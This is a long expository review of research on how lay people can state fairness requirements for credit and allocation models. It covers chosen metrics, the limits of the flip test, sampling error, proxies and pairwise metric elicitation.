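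On average, participants chose 6.15 features, about twice as many as experts usually check in this dataset. Gender and foreign worker status were chosen most often, by 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone number, and one called its use in credit decisions "nonsense". Sixteen people said they had chosen features that were irrelevant to repaying a loan for that reason. Participants may have chosen so many features partly because they were given a checklist of 20, and people tend to tick more items on a list than they would name in answer to an open question. Still, asking only about gender and race would have missed their concern about telephone registration.

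The participants produced 128 feature-metric pairs. The researchers published the full list, so readers can count people as well as pairs.

| Metric | Pairs | People who chose it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-flip test | 31 | 13 |
| Custom metric | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
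| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Equal opportunity looks more popular than conditional statistical parity in the count of pairs, but two people account for 14 of its 20 pairs. The flip test comes first in both counts. Its lead grows when custom metrics are included, with 20 of the 26 people using it at least once, alone or in a combination.

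The researchers counted 20 people who chose different metrics for different features. One used four metrics for four features: consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign worker status, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom metric for the purpose of the loan. Experts, by contrast, commonly apply one metric to everything. A study that asked each person for a single favourite would have missed this variation between features.

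Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most, but ten people chose the conditional version. Participants were choosing the best metric for each feature, not saying which metrics they could accept, so their choices don't amount to a rejection of equal approval rates in general. When Cheng and colleagues asked about demographic parity separately, 43.3% of the answers were "yes".

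Most custom metrics combined items already on the menu, such as equal opportunity and the flip test. Two people account for 13 of the 28 custom pairs, so demand for custom metrics was less widespread than it appears from the total. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people went further than combining menu items and started from their own ideas of fairness in everyday language.

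For the most common pairings, participants' average tolerance was stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts commonly allow. It was 6% for the flip test on age, 4.75% for the flip test on telephone registration, 3.5% for conditional statistical parity on dependents and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign worker status. But each average comes from three to six people, and individual thresholds in the study ranged from 0% to 40%.

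Participants also didn't have to accept a less accurate model, or a worse score on another metric, in return for a lower threshold. Some began by asking for perfect fairness and relaxed when they thought about what was feasible, which suggests that others would have relaxed too if they had seen the trade-offs. The percentages also measure different things. A 5% tolerance on equal opportunity allows a gap of five percentage points between groups, while on the flip test it allows the decision to change for one applicant in 20.

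### Did everyone understand?

Luo and colleagues report that all their participants understood the metrics, based on what people said while thinking aloud and how they answered follow-up questions. This is real evidence of understanding. Participants had far longer with the metrics than people in the scored tests, who did fairly badly, and a researcher was in the room to answer questions about the software. Many of their reasons also fit the metric they chose. For example, one person chose conditional statistical parity for dependents because they thought a bank should also look at the applicant's salary or savings.

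But the researchers didn't give anyone a scored test, and they don't say what would have counted as a misunderstanding. Their participants were also unusually well educated. Of the 30 recruits, 29 had a degree, including nine with a master's or a doctorate. Even so, nine participants said understanding the metrics and terms took a lot of time and effort.

Some of the published answers seem inconsistent with the claim that everyone understood. One participant combined consistency with the flip test for gender and thought that achieving one would make the other "come true". This is wrong because a model that doesn't take gender as an input gets a perfect score on the flip test but can still approve an applicant just above its cut-off and refuse a nearly identical one just below.

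Two other participants created a custom metric from equal opportunity and the "true negative rate", which is the share of people the model refuses among those who would not repay. If the model refuses 80% of these people in each group, it must approve the other 20% in each group. Equalising the true negative rate is therefore the same as predictive equality, and adding equal opportunity gives equalized odds, which was already one of the options. They may have meant something else, perhaps that the rate should be high as well as equal. But if they did mean equal rates, five of the 28 custom pairs weren't new metrics, and neither the participants nor the researchers seem to have noticed.

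The preferences still have value despite these mistakes, because a person can coherently want equalized odds whatever they call it. It is likely that most participants could say what appealed to them about a metric, and that fewer could have predicted how it would interact with the others. A few scored questions at the end of each session would have helped settle this.

### What the flip test leaves out

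Luo and colleagues want people to see the metrics, but their software simplifies the metrics too. The clearest example is the flip test, the most popular choice in the 2026 study. Both papers describe it as requiring that a person get the same decision in the actual world and in a world where they belonged to a different group. That sounds like the causal definition of counterfactual fairness, but the software only runs the flip test.

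Suppose a bank's model ignores gender and approves anyone who has been in their job for at least four years. It refuses a woman who has been in hers for only two because she took time out to look after her children. Changing "female" to "male" in her record doesn't alter the two years, so the model refuses her again and passes the flip test. The causal definition compares her with the person she would have been as a man. If that man would have stayed in work and reached five years in the job, the model would have approved him, so it fails the causal test.

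Someone who chose this metric because gender shouldn't affect a loan might be dismayed that the model passed. Someone else might think the bank is entitled to count job history, however it came about. The researchers wanted lay people to make this kind of value judgement, but it is already built into the formula.

The simplification makes practical sense because the causal version requires a theory of how gender affects employment, savings and everything else in the record, and experts would disagree about that theory. The flip test requires only the model. Participants could still have been told in a sentence or two that the test ignores indirect effects.

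A few people came close to spotting the problem on their own. In the 2025 study, the model gave almost no weight to age, gender or foreign worker status, so flipping them hardly changed any decisions. One participant noticed this and doubted that the flip test was much use, since they could still see a difference between the age groups. Another objected to conditional statistical parity because age can affect a person's credit history and employment. The same objection applies to the flip test, which this participant had ranked joint first.

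Other decisions were built into the software. It divided applicants into those under 25 and those aged 25 or over, so a 76-year-old participant in the 2026 study was in the same age group as a 26-year-old. The group metrics for age couldn't have revealed discrimination against older applicants. For the consistency metric, the researchers chose how to measure similarity and how many neighbours to compare, and five participants in the 2025 study worried about how anyone could measure similarity objectively. Explaining the metrics directly gives people more control than asking simpler questions, but researchers still decide a lot in advance.

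### Strict thresholds and small samples

Neither paper by Luo and colleagues describes telling participants about sampling error, the chance difference between a measured gap and the model's true gap. Such error matters a lot with a 5% threshold and only 200 applicants.

Suppose that 60 of the applicants are women and 140 are men, and that the model approves about 70% of each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap between their approval rates, is

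√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 140) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. A model with no true gap would therefore show a gap of more than 5 points in nearly half of all such samples, and a person with a 5% threshold would wrongly call it unfair. A model with a true gap of 10 points would pass about a fifth of the time.

The actual figures in the 2026 study were similar. The model approved 124 of 145 men (86%) and 46 of 55 women (84%). The gap of about 2 points is within a 5% threshold, but its standard error is 5.8 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of anything from about 13 points in favour of men to about 9 points in favour of women.

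Finer comparisons make the problem worse, and participants tended to prefer them to other group comparisons. Only 15 of the women had been in their jobs for more than four years, and the model approved 14 of them. One more refusal would have lowered their approval rate by almost 7 points. In the 2025 study, people tolerated gaps of 13 points on average between subgroups and 9 between whole groups. Tolerating larger gaps between subgroups makes statistical sense because subgroups are smaller, but participants said they did so because subgroups involve more features. The flip test has an advantage here because it compares each applicant with an altered copy of themselves. If the decision changes for 5% of 200 applicants, the standard error is only about 1.5 points.

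Software can deal with some of this. Verheyden and colleagues first gave their FairAware dashboard a warning about small groups, but people in a pilot study overlooked it. The final version hides these groups' scores and shows only their name, their size and a note that there isn't enough data. More data also helps. If a bank had 10,000 applicants, split between men and women as in the example, the gap would have a standard error of about 1 point, and the bank could check a 5% threshold fairly reliably. With 200 applicants, the difference between a 3% and a 6% threshold is smaller than the chance error in the gap.

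## Can people define fairness in terms of how the model works?

Most fairness metrics measure outcome fairness, and a researcher can calculate them from a model's decisions without knowing how it reached them. Some lay people care at least as much about procedural fairness, which concerns how the model reaches its decisions and especially which features it uses. The four people whom Luo and colleagues excluded from their longer credit study judged the model on procedural fairness, and the software couldn't handle such judgments.

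Much the same team then built software that could. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 18 people spent about 95 minutes each turning their own ideas of fairness into criteria that a computer could check. They produced 47 criteria, including 18 rules about how the model should use its features. So people can go beyond a fixed list of metrics, although these participants had a lot of help. Their most common rule also doesn't guarantee equal outcomes.

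### Turning ideas into criteria

The 18 participants had no training in AI, but 14 had a degree and five gave computing or IT as their field. They assessed a model trained on the German Credit Dataset to predict whether an applicant has good or bad credit. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

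A researcher explained the model and asked what fairness meant to the participant. The researcher then introduced eight standard metrics as examples, and the participant started writing criteria in software with four modules:

- To apply an existing metric, the participant picks a feature, decides which of its values to protect, and chooses a metric and a threshold. One person protected both applicants under 25 and those over 65.
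- To combine metrics, the participant joins them with "and" or "or", puts them in order of priority, or gives each a numerical weight. Every combination that people made used "and".
- To build a new outcome metric, the participant specifies a probability and the conditions under which to calculate it, using the true outcome, the model's prediction and the applicant's features.
- To set procedural rules, the participant states that a feature must contribute to the decision, must not contribute, or must count for more or less than another feature.

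| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Rule that leaves features out of the model | 10 | 9 |
| Other rule about how the model uses features | 8 | 8 |

The researchers count 32 of the 47 criteria as participants' own, which is a bit generous. Eight of the 32 combined menu items, and three of the six new outcome metrics were the false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom the model labels as bad. These three used the rate across all applicants, so a model could satisfy them even if most of the people it mislabeled were foreign workers. The rules about features departed most clearly from the menu.

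### One formula and one rule

One participant, P7, wanted the model to treat foreign workers and other applicants equally among people with bad credit who asked for short loans. In the notation of the loan example, with good credit taking the place of both approval and repayment, this is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, short loan, foreign worker) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, short loan, not a foreign worker)

Without the words "short loan", this would be predictive equality. The extra condition matters because a model could satisfy predictive equality overall while being harsher on foreign workers who want short loans and more lenient on those who want long ones.

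A criterion this specific may apply to very few people. The test data contained only 200 applicants, and when nobody fitted a participant's chosen group, the researchers generated artificial applicants that followed the patterns in the real data. They could then show a result immediately, but a bank couldn't use it as evidence of how its model treats real customers.

Another participant, P16, wrote a procedural rule with five parts. Writing w for a feature's weight, they are:

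- w(credit history) ≠ 0
- w(savings) ≠ 0
- w(gender) = 0
- w(age) = 0
- w(credit history) > w(f) for every other feature f

This is a clear view of what a lender should care about, but it is harder to check than it seems. A model that subtracts 0.03 for each month of a loan's length makes the same predictions as one that subtracts 0.36 for each year, yet the second weight is 12 times as large. Comparing weights therefore means little unless the features are on a common scale. Minus signs are also a problem, because a weight of −2 affects decisions more than a weight of +1, but the formula treats it as smaller.

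The software scores procedural rules by the share of their parts that the model satisfies. A model that breaks only the part about gender would score 80%, however much weight it puts on gender. Someone who set a fairness threshold of 25% would therefore accept a model that might rely heavily on gender. The researchers had to invent a score because no standard one existed, but theirs isn't a good measure of how badly a model breaks a rule.

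### How much help did people have?

At the end of the session, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts, much better than people did on the scored tests that followed brief explanations. The tests were different and the participants were well educated, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that people can learn a lot when someone spends an hour or more teaching them. But everyone answered the same ten questions, so the score doesn't measure whether P16 could have predicted how the five-part rule would affect approvals.

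The average workload was 7.00 out of 21, which the researchers describe as low. But this figure averages six ratings, including physical demand, which was naturally low for people sitting at a computer. Mental demand averaged 11.9 and effort 10.6. One participant rated mental demand at 20 and effort at 21 but had an overall score of only 8.2.

The researchers also did some of the work themselves, because their software couldn't express rules that leave a feature out of training or criteria based on the model's overall accuracy. By the paper's counts, these make up 13 of the 47 criteria, including the most common kind of procedural rule. Participants described or sketched what they wanted, a researcher helped structure the idea and wrote the code during the session, and the participant confirmed the result. This is also mediation, which Luo and colleagues had objected to in simplified elicitation,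 but here the participant can see and correct it.

That check can miss mistakes. The paper describes P7's short loans as lasting up to one year, but the published formula covers loans of up to 24 months, so at least one of these isn't what P7 meant. Some ideas can also be reasonably translated into a formula in several ways. Another participant said that if two applicants were otherwise identical, the one borrowing for a business should have priority over the one buying a television. That could mean a higher approval rate for business loans, a larger weight on the loan's purpose, or putting business borrowers first when the bank is short of money. The researcher's choice among these would affect which models pass.

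The set-up probably also encouraged procedural thinking. Before asking anyone about fairness, the researchers explained which features the law protects and how important each feature was to the model. So 18 out of 47 is not a reliable estimate of how often people think this way unprompted.

### Why leaving out gender doesn't equalise approvals

Computer scientists call it fairness through unawareness when a bank leaves features such as gender out of its model. One participant's rule excluded gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

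If the aim is for women and men to get loans at the same rate, this often fails. Suppose that 60% of women and 20% of men work part time. A model that never receives gender as an input approves 40% of part-time applicants and 80% of full-time applicants. For 100 women and 100 men, the results are:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time applicants | 60 | 20 |
| Part-time applicants approved | 24 | 8 |
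| Full-time applicants | 40 | 80 |
| Full-time applicants approved | 32 | 64 |
| Total approved | 56 | 72 |

The gap is 16 percentage points, which is the difference between the shares of women and men who work part-time (0.4) multiplied by the difference in approval rates between part-time and full-time applicants (0.4). Part-time work is a proxy for gender here, meaning that it carries information about gender. The bank could delete this feature too, but income and length of employment might also be proxies for gender, and each deletion would probably make the model less accurate.

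The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) cites research in which leaving out sensitive features made models less accurate without reducing discrimination. This presumably isn't true of every model. If a model directly penalises women, removing gender removes that penalty, although part of it may return through proxies. Removing gender can also hurt women. If women repay loans more often than men with the same record, a model without gender can't take this into account.

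Some participants distinguished between leaving gender out of the training data and including it but giving it no weight. The two approaches can produce different models. When a bank trains a model without gender, the weight on part-time work can grow because part-time work partly stands in for gender. If the bank trains the model with gender and then sets the weight on gender to zero, the weight on part-time work reflects differences between part-time and full-time workers of the same gender. This may shrink the gender gap in approvals, but it won't usually close it.

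People don't reliably notice proxies, even when they can see which features drive a decision. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Charts of each feature's influence made participants more likely to recognise the bias when gender was on the chart, but not when university was the proxy. In both cases, people with charts approved fewer women than people without them, perhaps because the charts made the model's advice look reasonable.

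Participants did better when they had the charts and the researchers also told them that the model was biased and that models can discriminate through proxies. In the university version, they became more likely to call the model unfair and approved more women. The disclosure always came halfway through the task, so some of the change could be due to practice or guessing what the researchers wanted. Still, a bank could easily state next to "part-time work" that 60% of women and 20% of men in its data work part time.

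### Relevance and respect

People who want to exclude gender may not be trying to equalise approval rates, so the arithmetic doesn't show that they are confused. It would be odd, for example, to interpret excluding telephone registration as a failed attempt at demographic parity.

One participant, P12, wanted to exclude gender, telephone registration and the purpose of the loan because they don't indicate a person's ability to repay. P12 would let the bank use age, reasoning that some age groups are riskier. This view about which information is relevant is consistent, and P12 could still hold it after seeing approval rates of 56% and 72%.

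Other people object to being judged as members of a group. In a workshop described in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022), one person said that "unfair is being stereotyped" and gave the example of assuming that someone with a certain postcode belongs to a certain community. Equal approval rates wouldn't resolve this complaint, because it is about respect.

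Both views have difficulties. Part-time work might predict repayment, so someone who cares about relevance has to decide whether predicting repayment is enough to make a factor relevant, or whether only income and past conduct should count. Every statistical model scores applicants by how similar people behaved, so a strict objection to stereotyping would rule out much more than postcodes. But lay stakeholders can take part in these disputes without a formula, because the disputes are about values.

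Some participants did care about outcomes. P6, who worried about historical bias against women, combined the attribute-flip test with demographic parity for gender. The model in the example passes the flip test but fails demographic parity. If P6 accepted a 5-point gap between women's and men's approval rates, the bank could satisfy both metrics without using gender. But its approval rates for part-time and full-time applicants could then differ by at most 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 points, instead of 40. P6 should see this big change in lending policy before insisting on both metrics.

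A badly designed question can make it impossible to tell why someone objects to a model. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) reports surveys about whether a system that recommends courses should use gender if this makes it more accurate but less likely to recommend science classes to women. Women objected more strongly than men, but someone who objects might dislike the use of gender itself or only its effect on women.

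When someone asks a bank to exclude gender, it would help if a researcher showed them the 56% and 72% figures and asked whether they are satisfied. The bank would need to know applicants' gender to calculate these figures, even if the model never uses it. One of the participants who wanted gender excluded came close to this point when they conceded that someone might collect it for statistical reasons.

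### Letting people adjust the model

Earlier tools let people change a model's weights directly. Nakao and colleagues gave 388 people, mostly from Europe, a model trained on a financial company's loan decisions. The model approved foreigners at 72% of the rate for citizens. Participants could label decisions as fair or unfair and use sliders to suggest new weights, and 230 suggested at least one.

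When the researchers averaged everyone's suggestions, the ratio rose to 81%. But when they applied each person's changes separately, 115 people's changes improved the ratio and 115 people's made it worse. These two groups differed in the weights they suggested for features such as credit risk and loan type, but not significantly in the weight they suggested for nationality. This suggests that proxies had a large effect on the results.

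The researchers concluded that not all users give good feedback. This conclusion seems unfair to the participants, who hadn't chosen the metric and couldn't see how their changes affected it. When asked how they had judged fairness, the participants mentioned affordability most often.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people the effects of their changes would help. In the first study, 58 people labelled loan decisions and adjusted weights without seeing the effects. Pooling their feedback raised the ratio of the approval rates for women and men from 76% to 77%. In the second study, 66 people saw two group metrics update after each change, but the gender ratio fell from 85% to 83% when the researchers pooled only the decisions that people had labelled unfair, and to 78% when they included the new weights. For age, the ratio fell from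 68% to 53% with the weights included. Taka and colleagues say that the gender results still count as fair because the ratio stays above 80%, but it does so only when the weights are left out.

The sliders were also misleading. The model combined many decision trees using XGBoost. The setting the researchers adjusted controls how likely XGBoost is to consider a feature when it builds a tree, and doesn't directly control how much the feature counts in a decision. A participant who moved gender close to zero could easily have believed that the model would almost ignore gender.

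Causal graphs are another way to show people how a model works. They have arrows from each feature to the features it seems to influence. In the part-time example, arrows from gender to part-time work and from part-time work to the decision would show that part-time work is a proxy for gender. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built such a graph into FairHIL, a tool for data scientists and loan officers at an Italian bank. A program can infer the arrows from data, but someone who knows about lending should check them.

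Lay people have made little use of these graphs. Only about a quarter of participants in the first study by Taka and colleagues clicked on any part of the graph, and the researchers dropped it from the second study. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, ten of the 70 participants used FairAware's graph for its intended task.

FairHIL also let users build their own metrics from features and arithmetic operators. Loan officers in the design workshops struggled with ideas such as precision, and the team gave them only one ready-made fairness metric. The officers had less trouble saying which features were inappropriate. Nakao and Yokota (2023) report in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* that loan officers wanted to tell data scientists about "questionable" features that the bank shouldn't use.

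Rules like those in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* make better use of that knowledge than sliders do, because someone moving a slider has to guess how the change will affect thousands of decisions. To propose a rule, such as that telephone registration shouldn't count, a person only has to give a reason. A data scientist can then retrain the model without that feature and report who gains and who loses.

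## How does simplified elicitation work?

Simplified elicitation asks people only to judge particular cases, without having to state a rule such as "telephone registration shouldn't count." It has four main designs.

| What the person sees | What the person answers | What the researcher computes |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants | Whether a fair model must treat them alike or favour one | Constraints for training a model |
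| Two models and their errors | Which model is better | The weights the person puts on each kind of error and on gaps between groups |
| A sum to divide, or decisions already made | A division, or "fair" or "unfair" | The metric that best fits the answers |
| Two options in a real decision | Which should come first | A model of the person's choices, which then votes |

### Judging two applicants

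In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask people about pairs of individuals. Given two loan applicants, Ann and Ben, a person can say that a fair model must treat them alike, must treat Ann at least as well as Ben, must treat Ben at least as well as Ann, or may treat them in any way. "Alike" becomes two constraints, because each applicant must do at least as well as the other. The "at least as well" answers become one constraint each, and the last answer adds none. Nobody has to say whether Ann deserves a loan, because the algorithm determines that from repayment data, within these constraints.

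It then looks for the most accurate model that respects the constraints. Members of a panel may contradict each other, and obeying everyone exactly could ruin the model's accuracy, so the problem includes some slack:

Minimise the model's error rate, subject to

- P(approve i) − P(approve j) ≤ γ + α(i, j), for every ordered pair of applicants
- the sum of w(i, j) × α(i, j), divided by the number of ordered pairs in the questionnaire, ≤ η

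Here w(i, j) is the share of the panel who think that j should do at least as well as i. The constant γ is the largest gap that doesn't count as a violation. The slack term α(i, j), which can't be negative, is the excess above γ for one pair, and η caps the average excess, with each pair weighted by w(i, j). The approvals are probabilities because the final model is a random mixture of simpler ones.

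Suppose 60% of a panel say that Ben should do at least as well as Ann, but the model approves Ann with probability 0.7 and Ben with probability 0.4. If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.2, and the pair adds 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, to the sum. With 20 ordered pairs in the questionnaire and no other violations, the average is 0.006. A cap of 0.01 would allow this average, but a cap of zero would force the bank to bring their approval probabilities within 0.1 of each other.

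The algorithm raises the penalty on whichever constraints the current model breaks, retrains the model, and repeats this many times. It then mixes the resulting models. Jung and colleagues prove that the mixture's error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error possible under the constraints, and that its violations exceed the permitted slack by only a small amount. More rounds make both margins smaller. They also prove that violations among new applicants will be close to those in the training data, given enough records and pairs. The first guarantee assumes a perfect training step, which is too slow in practice, so their experiments used an approximation. Neither guarantee shows that people's answers reflect what they really think.

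In a test of the method, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, and said whether the software should treat the two equally, which was a simpler question than the four-option version.

Enforcing the students' answers reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Without constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of the time. Some students' constraints could be almost met with little extra error, while for others the error rose steadily as unfairness was reduced. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference, since the error rate varied by nearly 8 percentage points at the same value of γ among students who chose about 16 constraints. Jung and colleagues put the worst constrained error at 50%, but that seems too high, because a model that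 predicted no rearrest for anyone would treat every pair alike and be wrong only 46% of the time.

Enforcing the students' answers more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, though the link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. A bank or court could also impose an ordinary fairness metric, since the algorithm accepts both kinds of constraint together. But the students weren't defendants, and Jung and colleagues present the study as a template for work with people the software affects.

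### Finding a weight with seven questions

Metric elicitation assumes that a person already gives stable weights to a model's different errors, even if they can't say what those weights are. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) estimates the weights by showing the person two models and asking which is better. It uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they have to give a score.

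The simplest case has one unknown weight. Suppose a bank's model can wrongly refuse people who would repay and wrongly approve people who would not, and that a person judges models by this cost:

cost = w × (wrongful refusals) + (1 − w) × (wrongful approvals)

The researcher wants to find w, which is between 0 and 1, and asks the person to choose between Model X and a Model Y that makes *a* fewer wrongful refusals and *b* more wrongful approvals. The person prefers Y if w × a is greater than (1 − w) × b, that is, if w is greater than b/(a + b). The researcher can choose a and b so that b/(a + b) is in the middle of the remaining range for w, and either answer then eliminates half of that range.

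The person in the table has a true w of 0.70, so they consider a wrongful refusal about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Errors are per 1,000 applicants.

| Question | Fewer wrongful refusals under Y | Extra wrongful approvals under Y | Tipping point | Choice | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.500 | Y | 0.500 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 0.750 | X | 0.500 to 0.750 |
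| 3 | 6 | 10 | 0.625 | Y | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 0.688 | Y | 0.688 to 0.750 |
| 5 | 9 | 23 | 0.719 | X | 0.688 to 0.719 |
| 6 | 19 | 45 | 0.703 | X | 0.688 to 0.703 |
| 7 | 39 | 89 | 0.695 | Y | 0.695 to 0.703 |

After seven choices between models, 1/128 of the original range remains, which is less than 1%. The person has made these choices without ever seeing the formula. Seven more would leave less than 0.01%.

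The published algorithm is a little more complicated because a bank can't build every model a researcher might want to show. For each possible weight, one achievable model does best. If the researcher lines these models up by weight, the person should like them more and more up to their own weight, then less and less. The algorithm compares models at several points on the line and discards the half that can't contain the favourite. This takes up to four comparisons per halving instead of one, but it also works for some metrics that aren't simple weighted sums. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the number of questions.

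### What happens when people slip

The seven-question search works only if every answer is right, because it never returns to a range it has discarded. If each answer is right with independent probability 0.9, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48%. The search is therefore slightly more likely than not to end with a range that doesn't contain the true weight.

An early mistake distorts the estimate much more than a late one. If the person in the table gets only the last question wrong, the middle of the final range is still within 0.01 of their true weight. If they get the first one wrong, the search covers only weights below 0.5 from then on. Six correct answers then raise the estimate to 0.496, which would mean the person cares about the two errors almost equally.

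One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If each question is asked three times, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and all seven majorities are right 82% of the time. This takes 21 answers. Asking five times raises the 82% to 94% but takes 35 answers. Repetition only corrects independent slips, so it doesn't help someone who has confused wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals and makes the same mistake every time.

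A more efficient remedy is to rule out no weights and assign each a probability. If answers are right nine times in ten, then after the first answer in the table, weights above 0.5 share 90% of the probability and weights below it share 10%. The next question therefore has its tipping point at 0.72, which splits the probability evenly, rather than at 0.75. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually shift the probability back below 0.5. An answer with this reliability carries only about 53% as much information as a fully reliable one, so even an ideal search needs about 13 questions to learn what seven fully reliable answers would reveal.

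Hiranandani and colleagues make the more convenient assumption that people choose wrongly only when they value two models almost equally. Early questions usually compare models that differ clearly, so serious early mistakes are rare. The error in the final weight then depends on the square root of the largest difference in value at which a person might still choose wrongly. This assumption is reasonable for hard choices, but it doesn't cover someone who misreads a chart or stops paying attention.

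### From errors to fairness between groups

The weight w doesn't yet say anything about groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, add gaps between groups to the cost. With two groups, A and B, and yes-or-no decisions, their formula is:

cost = (1 − λ) × [a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR] + λ × [b₁ × |FNR(A) − FNR(B)| + b₂ × |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|]

FNR is the false negative rate, here the share of payers the model refuses. The first bracket measures errors overall, the second measures the gaps between groups, and λ balances the two. If b₂ is zero, the second bracket measures only departures from equal opportunity. If b₁ is zero, it measures departures from predictive equality, and if both are positive, it is a weighted version of equalized odds. The answers therefore show which metric the person prefers and how much accuracy they would trade for it.

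The search has three stages:

1. The researcher shows models that treat both groups identically. The gaps are zero, so the choices reveal a₁ and a₂.
2. The researcher gives one group a trivial model, such as one that approves everyone, and varies the other group's model. It is then obvious which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values turn into ordinary subtraction and the search can find b₁ and b₂.
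3. With these weights known, one more halving search finds λ.

In simulations where a computer gave all the answers, the search recovered invented weights closely. The recovered metrics ranked 100 models on each of four real datasets almost exactly as the true metrics did, and standard metrics did worse. With a real person answering, the two-group case would take about 550 comparisons at the same precision, by the paper's formula. A looser tolerance would reduce this a lot, but the second stage would still be strange for the person, who would have to say which of two models is better when both approve everyone in Group B.

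The formula also can't represent a preference for demographic parity or predictive parity, because it doesn't include approval rates or precision. The method will still infer a set of weights for someone who cares about either, and those weights can mislead.

The thesis *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) reports a trial with ten people that concerned cancer diagnosis and didn't compare groups. All the participants were graduate students or had a master's or doctorate, and half had no expertise in machine learning. They saw charts of how two computer systems had labelled 100 patients, and chose the system they would prefer their doctor to use. After the search had narrowed the weight to a range of 0.05, they compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random.

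The inferred weights correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's later choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten participants. This is encouraging, but the thesis has no baseline. Most participants said they preferred the system that missed fewer cancers, so a rule based only on missed cancers might have done nearly as well.

The weights varied widely. A missed cancer was as bad as about 1.8 false alarms for one participant and about 31 for two others. The 31 figure is very imprecise because a small change in a weight close to 1 changes the ratio a lot. Everyone knew which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. Participants agreed that comparing two systems was easier than judging how much worse one mistake was than the other.

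### Dividing money and labelling decisions

Researchers can also ask people to divide something. Suppose a person has $10,000 to lend to two applicants, one with a 90% chance of repaying and one with a 60% chance. An equal split gives them $5,000 each. A split in proportion to their chances gives them $6,000 and $4,000, and a lender who cares only about repayment gives everything to the first. The researcher checks which principle's split is closest to the person's answer. If the answer falls between two splits, a second question with different chances can show which principle fits better. If the second applicant's chance is only 30%, for example, the proportional split becomes $7,500 and $2,500, while the equal split stays the same.

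People may not follow a single principle, though. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) reviews experiments on dividing goods, including bargaining experiments by Herreiner and Puppe. Their participants cared first about avoiding inequality and waste, and considered whether anyone would envy another person's share only once those concerns were satisfied. A researcher who reported only the best-fitting principle would miss the concern about envy.

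People can also label decisions as fair or unfair. Suppose someone objects when a model gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in telephone registration, but not when the two have very different savings. A researcher can infer that this person gives savings much more weight when judging how similar two people are. With enough labels, an algorithm can estimate a weight for every feature, and these weights define the similarity measure required for metrics such as consistency.

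Jung and colleagues describe an algorithm by Gillen and others that learns from objections of this kind but assumes the objections fit a simple similarity formula exactly. Their own method doesn't assume this, so it is safer if people are inconsistent. However, it gives the bank only a list of constraints and a model, without a metric that anyone could use to check a different model.

### Models that vote

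The most ambitious project of this kind involves 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff used to choose each recipient by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food can go to people who need it less.

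In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an algorithm with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Of the 23 participants at the start, 15 completed all the individual sessions. Earlier interviews had suggested which factors mattered, including distance, poverty and how recently an organisation had received food.

In *WeBuildAI*, each person compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated the weight they gave to each factor. The person's model adds up the weighted factors to score each recipient, then ranks recipients by score. People could also write a scoring rule themselves, compare examples of each model's decisions, and pick the model that represented them better. So the project wasn't purely simplified elicitation, and participants could correct an inference they disliked.

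When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks them Near, Middle, Far, a pantry worker's ranks them Far, Middle, Near, and a donor's ranks them Middle, Near, Far. Middle gets four points, Near three and Far two, so Middle ranks first overall, although each recipient has one first place. A dispatcher then sees the recommendations, their scores and each stakeholder group's average ranking of them.

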